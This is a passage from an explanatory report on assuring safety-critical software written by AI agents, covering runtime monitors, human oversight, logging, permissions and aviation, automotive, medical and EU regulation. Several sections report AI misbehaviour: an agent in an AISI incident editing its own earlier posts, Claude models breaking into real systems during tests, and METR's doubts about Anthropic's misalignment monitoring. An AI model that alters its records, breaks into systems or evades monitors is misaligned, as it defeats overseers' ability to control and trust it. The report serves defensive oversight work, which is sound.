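The margin must allow for the time this takes. Suppose an excess of 0.5 millilitres is enough to cause harm, and the motor cannot pump faster than 1,200 millilitres an hour, or a third of a millilitre a second. The three readings take up to 0.3 seconds and the motor needs 0.2 seconds to stop, so another 0.17 millilitres may reach the patient. The margin can therefore be at most 0.33 millilitres. In general:

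L ≤ H − r × T

L is the monitor's margin, H is the excess at which harm begins, r is the fastest rate the hardware can reach, and T is the longest time from crossing the limit to standstill.

The formula does not depend on the dose routine, because r is the motor's physical maximum, not the rate the routine should request. The bound therefore holds even if the routine overflows, confuses its units or contains a date check that someone hid there. The developer does not have to list the routine's faults, but does have to show that the sensor is accurate, the monitor's code is correct, the motor responds correctly to the monitor, and 0.5 millilitres is the right threshold. If the monitor has 200 lines, an engineer can read it in about an hour, and proving it correct is far more practical than doing the same for the 40,000 lines around it.

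Adelard describes this as a common architecture for complex systems with components that engineers do not fully trust, so it predates code written by models. It moves most of the burden of proof to the monitor, as a formula for one infusion makes clear:

P(overdose) = P(routine delivers too much) × P(monitor misses it, if the routine delivers too much)

An earlier example assumed that a flow sensor would stop 99 of every 100 wrong doses. By the rule for failure-free tests, the sensor must stop about 300 forced overdoses without a miss to support that figure with 95% confidence. Those overdoses should also resemble the ones a faulty routine would cause. A monitor that catches every sudden surge may miss a slow excess smaller than the sensor's error, so unknown failures are still partly a problem.

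The monitor also provides no evidence that the pump treats patients. Adelard points out that a random number generator would pass the same kind of test if every output within the limits were safe. The dose routine still needs evidence that it delivers the right amount, but an error is less likely to kill someone.

### Why fixed code is easier to monitor than an AI component

Adelard groups monitors by what they check. The pump's monitor checks behaviour. An environment monitor checks that conditions stay within the range in which engineers have shown the system to be safe, and a health monitor checks the system for signs of internal problems.

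Each monitor is harder to build for a trained model. An environment monitor for a robot's camera would have to decide whether the lighting is good enough, which may itself require a trained model. A health monitor may rely on the model's own confidence score, which Adelard says should not be read as a probability. For the pump, an environment monitor could simply reject volumes above one litre, and the health monitor could be a watchdog timer, which stops a device when its program no longer sends a regular signal.

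The pump's output is also easier to check than an AI component's. Adelard argues that probably no conventional program can compute the right answer for every input to an AI component, since engineers would otherwise have used that program instead. Engineers would probably have to hand control to a person when the component fails. The pump's correct volume is the one entered on the keypad, and a few lines of code can compare it with the sensor's measurement.

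A system can also hold some outputs until they pass a check. Before a hospital's scheduling service publishes tomorrow's timetable, a short program can confirm that no surgeon or operating theatre has two bookings at once. If the check fails, the old timetable stays in force. Adelard gives the example of testing a planned sequence of actions in a simulation, and notes that a high failure rate can be acceptable when a reliable check selects the output people use.

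### Where monitors fail

The pump's monitor depends on a safe state, and for some drugs there may not be one. A patient can usually do without a painkiller for ten minutes, but a patient whose blood pressure depends on a continuous infusion may not survive the interruption. The fallback could keep the motor at the last rate a nurse confirmed, but this would be dangerous if that rate was wrong. A second pump might be the only good solution, and the developer would then have to show how quickly it takes over.

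The safe state can also change during use. The lock on the A320's thrust reversers acted as a monitor in flight, but became a hazard once the aircraft was on the runway at Warsaw. Testing therefore has to cover each phase of operation and the transitions between them.

A monitor doesn't prevent harm that falls within the permitted range. If the nurse types 40 instead of 4.0, the keypad entry and the sensor reading still match. A limit for each drug would catch some of these errors, but it would also stop treatment for the occasional patient who needs an unusual dose. Adelard describes the same trade-off for AI components, where tighter limits are easier to check but reduce the benefit of using the system. In the hospital's timetable, a rule against double bookings would not catch an urgent scan booked for three months' time unless someone had also thought to add a rule about urgency.

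The monitor may also share the main program's fault. Suppose it reads the programmed volume from the dose routine's memory to save a cable. If a nurse enters 2.5 millilitres and the routine drops the decimal point, the monitor checks the flow against 25 millilitres and lets the pump deliver ten times the dose. Separate wiring wouldn't help if one model misread the units in the same way when writing both programs. In the missile experiment, agents from different companies similarly chose the wrong circle. It is safer to have someone else derive the monitor's limits from the list of hazards, without looking at the main program's specification.

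False alarms can also make a sound design fail. Suppose the routine delivers too much once in 10,000 infusions, and the monitor stops one infusion in 1,000 when nothing is wrong. Ten out of eleven alarms will then be false, and nurses may start to reset the pump without looking. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) warns that frequent false positives can put operators under stress and increase risk. The safety case should therefore state the false-alarm rate alongside the rate of missed failures.

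### What a person can supervise

When there is no automatic fallback, developers tend to name a person as the safeguard. This may satisfy a legal duty of oversight, but whether it prevents harm depends largely on whether that person has time to act. Suppose a pump fails without an alarm and the excess dose becomes dangerous after two minutes. A nurse who visits each pump every 15 minutes has about a 13% chance of arriving in time. An alarm she can hear from the corridor would help far more than asking her to be vigilant.

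Adelard breaks the response to an error into stages. An operator suspects that something is wrong, establishes that there is an error, finds its cause, stops it from doing more harm and corrects it. The order can change in an emergency. For example, a nurse can switch off a pump without knowing why it failed. A test of control should therefore measure how long she takes to switch it off, and leave diagnosis to the engineers.

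She can only do this for failures she can recognise. Adelard treats a failure as undetectable if the output is plausible but wrong, and warns against assuming that operators will intervene in such cases. Its risk table gives an undetectable failure with a minor effect on safety the same "medium" rating as an obvious failure with a significant effect. Adelard is writing about AI components, but a dose that is wrong by 20% looks just as plausible when it comes from ordinary code.

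People can supervise more closely by approving each important decision before it takes effect. Adelard considers this the most realistic arrangement for AI in nuclear plants, but says that it may not suit fast decisions or large volumes of data. With highly autonomous systems, people may only read logs and look for trends. A hospital can test whether its approvals catch errors by holding a rehearsal in which it plants errors in the timetables that a manager signs off. If she approves 18 of 20 faulty timetables, her approval is weak evidence that the other timetables she signs are correct.

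An operator's skill can also fade. Adelard says that operators need to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves before they can take responsibility for an AI's output. After five years with an automatic scheduler, a hospital may have nobody left who can draw up a timetable by hand. An occasional day without the software would show whether staff can still do it.

### Repairing code that nobody has read

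A safe state gives the maintenance team time, but they still have to find the fault. If an agent wrote the code and nobody read it closely, the team may have to start without knowing how it works.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured part of this loss with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone and produced another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted faults in both methods, such as a reversed condition or a number off by one, and asked the participants to find them. They did not mention this task beforehand, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard. On average, participants finished 20% faster and found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written alone.

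That is a modest loss, but the experiment probably shows the problem at its mildest. Each task was a single method, and participants looked for the faults in the same session in which they produced the code. They also used a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, which failed one of the three tasks at the first attempt in all ten trials, so some participants must have had to engage with its code. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

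Oertel and colleagues summarise other experiments, whose results vary. Balepur and others found that students who built a website with a coding agent could recall and explain much less of their own code than students who used a chatbot. Alakmeh and others studied 21 participants and found no major difference in comprehension between people who worked with and without AI.

AI-generated code may be no harder to maintain than code written without AI. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. New participants, who had not seen the code before, then extended it without AI. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI-assisted code and the rest in how long this took or in the quality of the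 outcome.

The two experiments are compatible, because Borg and colleagues tested newcomers, who had no memory of either kind of code, whereas Oertel and colleagues tested the people who had produced it. When AI writes the code, a team may therefore lose a person who already knows the program, as it does when a human programmer resigns. But Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, before coding agents became common, and people still wrote much of the AI-assisted code. Their results don't show that 40,000 lines from an agent would be as easy to extend.

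There is little evidence from longer projects. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) examined 508 AI-generated files in 100 repositories and found that they changed less often than human-written files. The AI-generated files may have needed less repair, but developers may also have understood them too poorly to change them, or used AI mainly for less important files. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of published studies, reports that researchers typically infer maintainability from patterns in the code rather than from the effort of maintaining it.

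Some teams respond by handing repairs back to the agent. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one developer says that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". His team gives the bug to the AI, then runs the team's regression tests to check that old behaviour still works. This can be reasonable for maintaining a web shop, but for a pump, accountable people have to decide whether the repair is safe. They cannot rely on regression tests to reveal problems in behaviour the tests don't cover.

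A developer can test whether its own program can be controlled by running a drill. An independent engineer plants faults in a copy of the program, and the people who would be on call try to find and fix them. If they normally use an agent, they should use it in the drill, but they should also try some faults without it, since the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time a real fault appears. Small drills leave a lot of doubt. If a team fixes ten out of ten faults within four hours, it can be 95% confident only that it would miss that deadline for at most 26% of similar faults. Fixing thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%.

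How fast the repair must be depends on how long the safe state can last. A hospital with spare pumps can withdraw the faulty ones for weeks. But if its scheduling service fails and staff can manage on paper for only one day, a three-day repair is too slow, and the hospital has to restore an earlier version instead.

### Live systems that an agent keeps changing

Version control keeps every old program, but stored data can make it hard to restore an earlier version of the scheduling service. If the new version has stored six hours of bookings in a new format, the old one may not be able to read them. A rehearsal should restore the old version after the new one has handled realistic data, then count the lost and damaged bookings. Restoring the old version cannot undo some effects, such as letters that have already told patients to come on the wrong day.

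Permissions limit which parts an agent can change. The agent might be allowed to edit the booking pages but not the program that checks for double bookings, the hidden tests, the release rules or the logs. The computer system has to enforce these limits, since instructions alone can't stop the agent from making a forbidden change. An auditor can test the limits by logging in with the agent's account and attempting each forbidden change. Every attempt should fail, and the team should repeat the test whenever it changes the access settings.

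Staged release limits how many people a bad change reaches. The team first gives the new version a small share of the work and increases that share only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a group of hospitals makes 10,000 bookings a day and a new fault spoils one in 1,000. If the new version handles 1% of bookings for a day, there is about a 10% chance that it spoils at least one. For a 95% chance of at least one spoiled booking, it has to handle about 3,000 bookings, which takes 30 days at 1% or three days at 10%. The team can then catch the fault only if someone notices a spoiled booking.

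An agent that ships new code every night will replace each version before such a trial can finish. The hospitals could release the changes together once a week, or replay old bookings through the new version before any patient depends on it. They could also let the agent change the colour of a page every night but hold back changes that affect who gets an appointment. Without a rule like these, staged release catches only the faults that appear within hours.

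Logs let people reconstruct what changed, who approved it and which model wrote it. Rein argues that supervisors of an AI that might act against them should treat whatever it writes as untrusted and protect the recording tools as security-critical. In the AISI incident, for example, the agent edited its own earlier posts. The scheduling agent should therefore be able to add entries to its log but not alter or delete them.

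Complete logs are of little use if nobody finds the important entries. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and found three cases. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

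Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at one a minute would take a person about 77 working years, so some automation was unavoidable. But a Claude model was checking the records of other Claude models, and it may share their blind spots. The search found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but by the 95% rule a search that misses half of all such cases could still do that well by luck. A team can get a better estimate for its own logs by planting more test events and counting how many the search finds.

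### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic had to argue that it controls agents as well as fixed code. Part of the report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment. These safeguards include monitoring, reviews of code changes and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is low.

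In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

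Anthropic and METR therefore reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and those reasons affect how long it holds. If an agent has done no harm because it isn't capable enough, switching to a stronger model can immediately remove that protection. A hospital whose scheduling agent has a clean record should ask whether this is why the agent has done no harm. Tested permissions and a rehearsed rollback are more likely to keep working after a change of model, although the team has to repeat the tests.

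The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. An auditor who reads only the developer's account can find gaps in the argument, but can't check whether the monitoring works as described.

Giving an assessor more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a different subject, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and METR saw far more internal material for it. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could disclose that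 there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Claims about what a hospital's scheduling agent would do if nobody were watching are similarly hard to check, whereas any laboratory with a pump and a stopwatch circuit can check whether the pump's motor stops within half a second.

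## What regulators and courts ask for now

A manufacturer has to produce evidence such as the pump's stopping time only if a rule or a court requires it. As of December 2026, none of the main safety standards for aircraft, cars or medical devices requires stronger evidence because a model wrote the code. They treat the code as ordinary software and the model mainly as a development tool. Most newer rules with "AI" in the title concern AI components, so they may not apply to code that a model wrote.

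| Rule | Code that a model wrote | AI component | Model as a development tool | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 (aircraft) | Yes, like any code | Poor fit | Yes, if nobody verifies its output | In use |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | No | Yes | Separate work under way | Proposal |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (aircraft) | No | Yes, up to level C | No | Draft |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Yes | In part | Yes | In use |
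| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (industry) | Through the tool | Yes | Yes | Draft |
| IEC 62304 (medical software) | Yes | Yes, but not the learning | Little | In use |
| FDA software assurance guidance | In factories and quality systems only | The same | The same | In use, not binding |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, in connected products | Yes, in connected products | No specific duty | Applies in part |
| EU AI Act | Generally no | Yes | Some duties for the model's vendor | Main high-risk duties postponed |
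| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes | Yes | Unsettled | For products from after 9 December 2026 |

### Tool qualification in aviation

DO-330, the companion to DO-178C, sets out what a team must show to qualify a tool before relying on it. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the standards' user group, the Forum for Aeronautical Software, says a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step in DO-178C and nobody verifies its output. Aviation projects typically don't qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program, which also checks the compiler's output.

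Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, explains that the qualification level depends on what the tool does and on the level of the aircraft software. DO-178C combines the two as follows, with examples of what a model might do:

| What the tool does | Example with a model | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | Writes code that nobody verifies | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
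| Automates a check and so justifies dropping other work | Reviews code so that the team can test less | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only automates a check | Looks for breaches of the coding rules | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1, the strictest tool qualification level, has 76 objectives, and TQL-5, the least strict, has 14. A language model would be very hard to qualify at TQL-1, which requires evidence of how the tool's makers developed it. The requirements for a conventional code generator can state what code it should produce from each kind of diagram. Nobody has written such a specification for a model that accepts any request in English.

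TQL-5 looks much easier, because the Forum for Aeronautical Software describes it as a "full black box approach" that requires no record of how the tool was made. A model that only checks code could in principle qualify this way, but the team would still have to show that it finds what it is supposed to find. Most of the agents in the review experiment described earlier would have failed that test.

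Most teams will therefore want to verify the model's output so that they don't have to qualify the model itself. EASA endorses this approach for AI-based tools in the paper mentioned in the first section, which was written for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities and is not a rule. If an organisation relies on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without verifying that output, EASA wants the organisation to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

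Full verification under DO-178C takes a lot of work. Someone has to show that the source code meets the low-level requirements, fits the architecture, follows the coding standard, traces to its requirements, and is verifiable, accurate and consistent. Pothon notes that a qualified checking tool can do part of this work, but matters such as worst-case running time, memory use and floating-point arithmetic need further analysis.

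A team that qualifies its code generator may be able to claim credit for some of the requirements-based tests, because the qualification work included equivalent tests. According to Pothon, a team that instead verifies the output of an unqualified generator can't reduce its testing at all. A model can therefore save time on writing level A code, but not on testing it.

Using a second model for verification would resemble an arrangement Pothon describes with two conventional code generators. Both generators produce code from the same diagram, and a checker compares the results. The generator whose code goes into the aircraft needs no qualification, but the other generator and the checker together must be qualified to TQL-5. The developer must also prevent the two generators from making the same mistake, for example by having separate teams build them or by using different technical methods.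 Even a shared library can defeat the claim that they are dissimilar. Pothon presents this as his own view, because the industry forum could not agree on the subject. Two language models trained on much of the same text would have trouble meeting the condition of dissimilarity, as the shared mistake about circles suggests.

### What aviation's new AI rules cover

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They contain general standards on assurance, human factors and ethics for AI systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. EASA plans a second proposal that would adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation.

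EASA's Concept Paper is guidance for companies that want approval before the rules are ready. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The guidance concerns AI that performs a function in operation, while a separate EASA workstream on trustworthy AI tools is closer to coding agents. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists that workstream for 2024 to 2027.

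The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 is also unfinished. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. After a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee had aimed for June. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to models that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in use, and to software no higher than level C. DO-178C still covers conventional software around such a model, and it also covers a cargo-hold smoke detector whose fixed code was generated by a model.

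The same slides explicitly state assumptions behind current certification, including that design is "done by humans for humans". This supports the premise that existing standards partly assume a human author. But the committee was explaining that AI components need new rules because people cannot directly understand a trained model's design. Code from a coding agent breaks only the "by humans" half of the assumption if people can still read it.

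Structural coverage is more informative for model-written code than for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a neural network's neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing. Model-written C code has ordinary branches, so a gap in coverage still shows which code the tests missed.

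Bezzecchi and colleagues also compare how the two main regulators handle AI components. EASA started with general guidance and at first accepted no AI components at levels A or B. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects. For example, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network complies with the rules. The network suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, and its function is level D because the pilot can ignore the suggestion.

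The FAA has taken only preliminary steps on generated code. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, it planned to draft a policy memo by the end of that year on AI used in developing airborne systems, and to ask applicants to disclose certain uses of AI early. It made language models for software development, testing and traceability a high research priority, noting that models can invent material but that people also make errors in this work. No FAA policy specific to AI-written flight code appears to have followed, so applicants still must work from DO-178C and their discussions with the agency.

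### Tool confidence in cars and industrial plant

Under ISO 26262, the car standard, a team first assesses a tool's impact, which is whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into safety-related software or fail to detect one. The team then assesses error detection, which is how confident it is that the rest of its process would prevent or catch the error. The two assessments determine the tool confidence level (TCL). Despite the name, a higher TCL means the team needs more evidence that the tool is reliable.

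| | High confidence of catching tool errors | Medium confidence | Low or unknown confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool cannot introduce or miss a safety-related error | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Tool can introduce or miss one | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A coding agent that writes brake software can introduce an error, so its tool confidence level (TCL) depends on the checks that follow. If engineers write tests from the requirements, run a static analyser and read the code, they might justify high confidence that errors will be caught. The agent would then be TCL1 and need no qualification. If the agent wrote the tests in the same conversation as the code, that confidence would be hard to defend, because such tests miss most subtle faults. The same agent could therefore be TCL1 at one company and TCL3 at another.

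For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard lists four ways to qualify a tool:

- a record of successful use
- an evaluation of how the tool's makers developed it
- validation of the tool itself
- development of the tool under a safety standard

For TCL3 tools on the most critical car software, the standard favours the last two. A record of use counts only for the same version of the tool, used for the same purpose under comparable conditions, so a team has to start a new record whenever the model changes.

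IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, instead divides tools into classes. A text editor that adds nothing to the program is T1, a test tool that could miss a fault is T2, and a compiler is T3 because its output ends up in the program. A coding agent belongs in T3 for the same reason. For a T3 tool, the developer needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Vendors don't promise that a model's code will be correct, so this evidence would do little to show that it is. Alternatively, the standard lets the developer control the failures that the tool's mistakes could cause. An independent monitor like the pump's could form part of the case that those failures are controlled.

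ISO/IEC is preparing more specific rules in TS 22440, the planned successor to its 2024 technical report. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, a set of workshop slides from June 2026, highlights the draft's appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Drafts at that stage can still change considerably, so a developer can use the appendix for planning but can't yet claim to comply with it.

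### Medical devices

IEC 62304 classifies medical software by the harm a failure could cause: no injury for class A, minor injury for class B, and death or serious injury for class C. The pump's dose routine would normally be class C, but the class can be lower if something outside the software, such as an independent cut-off, reduces the risk enough. For class C, the developer has to document the detailed design of each software unit and verify the code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

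A dose routine that a model has just written for this pump doesn't naturally fit the standard's category of software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. SOUP is either generally available software that nobody developed for the medical device, such as a public database library, or software from an earlier project without adequate records of its development. The cardiologists' prototype in Innolitics' example fits the second description better, if the cardiologists kept no adequate records.

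Classifying the new routine as SOUP would not help the manufacturer much anyway. The manufacturer must specify what a SOUP item has to do and what it needs to run, consider how its failures could contribute to harm, and examine any published list of its known faults. A popular library may have such a list because thousands of people use it, but the new routine has no other users to report faults.

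The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance of 3 February 2026, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, covers software that companies use to make medical devices or manage their quality, and explicitly includes AI tools. It gives no recommendations for verifying the software in the device.

Suppose an agent writes both the pump's dose routine and a factory program that measures the flow from each finished pump. The guidance covers the factory program. The manufacturer can choose a level of testing that matches the risk, including unscripted testing, and can draw on its suppliers' validation work. The FDA calls this a "least-burdensome approach". If the manufacturer also uses an agent to automate tests of the factory program, the guidance covers that agent too, as a supporting tool.

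The FDA's older guidance on software validation still applies to the dose routine. There the agency warned that testing alone is often not enough to show that software is fit for its intended use, and encouraged developers to prevent defects during development. A manufacturer that accepted the routine without a design or a review therefore could not expect a large test report to be enough to show that the routine is fit for use.

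In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on devices that contain generative AI. It would cover an app that uses a language model to answer patients' questions, but not an infusion pump that runs fixed code written by a model.

### Nuclear plant

In Britain, the two legs of nuclear practice apply to a computer-based safety system whoever wrote its code, but it is harder to know what the supplier did. In a report commissioned by the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Adelard calls the use of generative AI to write and test software a matter "of particular concern" and expects it to become more common in bought-in products. The report is a consultant's warning and places no new duty on suppliers, so a plant that buys a valve controller may receive model-written code without being told.

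The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew on a Southwest Research Institute study of how well the commission's guides suit AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute found potential gaps in 71 guides. It judged the guides on safety-related software adequate for both AI and other software, though they might need additions. Most of the potential conflicts came from rules that assume a person will perform an action, such as a periodic test, but most requirements specify only that someone or something must complete the action.

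The study mainly considered AI that would help to run a plant. Its results suggest that existing American rules do not rule out model-written code. They do not indicate how much evidence an inspector would accept for such code.

### European laws that apply across industries

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, such as a home smoke alarm with an app. It excludes medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment, which have their own rules. Manufacturers must assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix any found later during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027.

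A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more detail within 72. This duty has applied since 11 September 2026, even for older products, and the Act has no exception for AI-generated code.

Manufacturers must also keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. It could show that the smoke alarm contains a certain encryption library, but the Act does not require it to show which functions a model wrote, so a buyer who wants to know has to ask the manufacturer.

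The EU AI Act regulates AI systems, which it defines by what they do in use. Waller gives the core of the definition as technology that "infers from the inputs received how to generate outputs". The pump's dose routine applies fixed rules to the number a nurse enters, so it is almost certainly not an AI system, even though an AI system wrote it. A sentence in the Act's preamble leaves a little doubt, because it excludes systems based on rules defined "solely by natural persons", which does not describe a routine written by a model. But a routine that falls outside this exclusion must still meet the definition to count as an AI system.

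The image classifier in a robot does fit, and may be high-risk if it serves a safety function. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In aviation, the Act works through the sector's own rules, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act.

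The company that sells a general-purpose model has duties under the AI Act too, including technical documentation. These duties concern the model and don't establish that any program it writes is safe. The agent that edits a hospital's scheduling service every night is also an AI system, but ordinary appointment scheduling does not appear to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### The burden of proof after an injury

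A manufacturer must satisfy the regulator before selling a pump. But in a European product liability case, the burden of proof starts with the injured patient, who must prove that the pump was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. The patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The new Product Liability Directive keeps this starting point but gives claimants more help. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether or not it runs inside a device. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

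A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The manufacturer may then have to hand over relevant source code, test results or agent transcripts. The court must keep the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Certain findings then allow it to presume part of the case:

| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
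|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
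| Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

If the log shows that a nurse entered 2.5 millilitres and the pump delivered 25, that is an obvious malfunction, and the patient's lawyer does not have to find the fault in the code. If the pump instead delivered 20% too much overnight and left no clear record, the patient would probably need disclosure or the presumption for complex cases.

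The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and mentions cases where a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. These examples fit a robot's image classifier better than a pump routine, because an expert can read the routine and point to the line that overflows. A claimant might still argue that 40,000 lines of agent-written code are too complex to analyse at reasonable cost. Judges will have to decide this case by case, and European courts have not yet had a chance to apply the new rules.

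Poor records put the manufacturer at a disadvantage. The disclosure rule covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so a company that never recorded why its agent chose a 16-bit integer is not withholding anything. But if the court presumes a defect for another reason, the company will have less evidence to rebut the presumption.

The directive also connects liability to safety regulation. Suppose a connected smoke alarm goes on sale in 2028 with a known vulnerability, and an attacker exploits the vulnerability to silence the alarm before a fire. If the injured householder shows that the manufacturer broke a requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act that was meant to prevent such harm, the court can presume that the alarm was defective. Compliance can help the manufacturer's defence, but it does not create a presumption that the alarm was free of defects.

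A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The test is objective, so a company cannot defend itself by saying that its own engineers had not read the code or could not explain the model. The defence would probably fail for the pump's overflow, because a static analyser could have found it.

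A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from software updates under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company whose AI agent changes a product every night could therefore be liable for a defect that did not exist the day before.

The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. It could cover a hospital that has an AI agent build its scheduling service, and a patient injured because the service lost an urgent referral might then sue the hospital as the manufacturer.

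It is less clear whether the patient could also sue the company that supplied the model. A component maker can be liable, but the preamble says that "the mere source code of software" is not a product. The supplier could argue that it provided only text, which the hospital chose to run. The directive compensates only individuals, so the hospital might try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract.

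## Which evidence can reasonably be required

Existing rules give a regulator little help in deciding whether one more test or record for AI-generated software is worth demanding. A demand is reasonable if it meets four conditions:

1. The evidence would probably look different if the software were unsafe.
2. Developers can produce it at a cost in proportion to the harm a failure could do.
3. An outsider can check it.
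4. Developers would find it hard to satisfy without making the software safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe a way to measure how well evidence separates a claim from its opposite. It compares the probability of seeing evidence e if the claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. A dose routine that fails once in 1,000 infusions has about a 1% chance of passing 4,600 random tests, while a perfect one always passes, so passing them all scores 0.98. Approval by a model that accepts 95% of correct changes and 80% of wrong ones scores 0.09. Bloomfield and Rushby usually advise against putting numbers on such judgements, but even a rough "high" or "low" exposes evidence that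 would have appeared whether or not the claim was true.

The evidence required should be proportionate to the harm it could prevent. Suppose an independent test campaign costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $10 million of harm. On average it prevents $500,000 of harm, so it is worth requiring. If the worst fault would only waste $20,000 of staff time, the same campaign prevents $1,000 of harm on average, far less than it costs.

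An outsider can check a measurement more easily than an opinion. Philipp, for example, made a pass-or-fail test for whether his agents' encryption code leaks its keys through timing. A regulator can repeat that test instead of relying on a senior engineer's feeling that the code looked sound.

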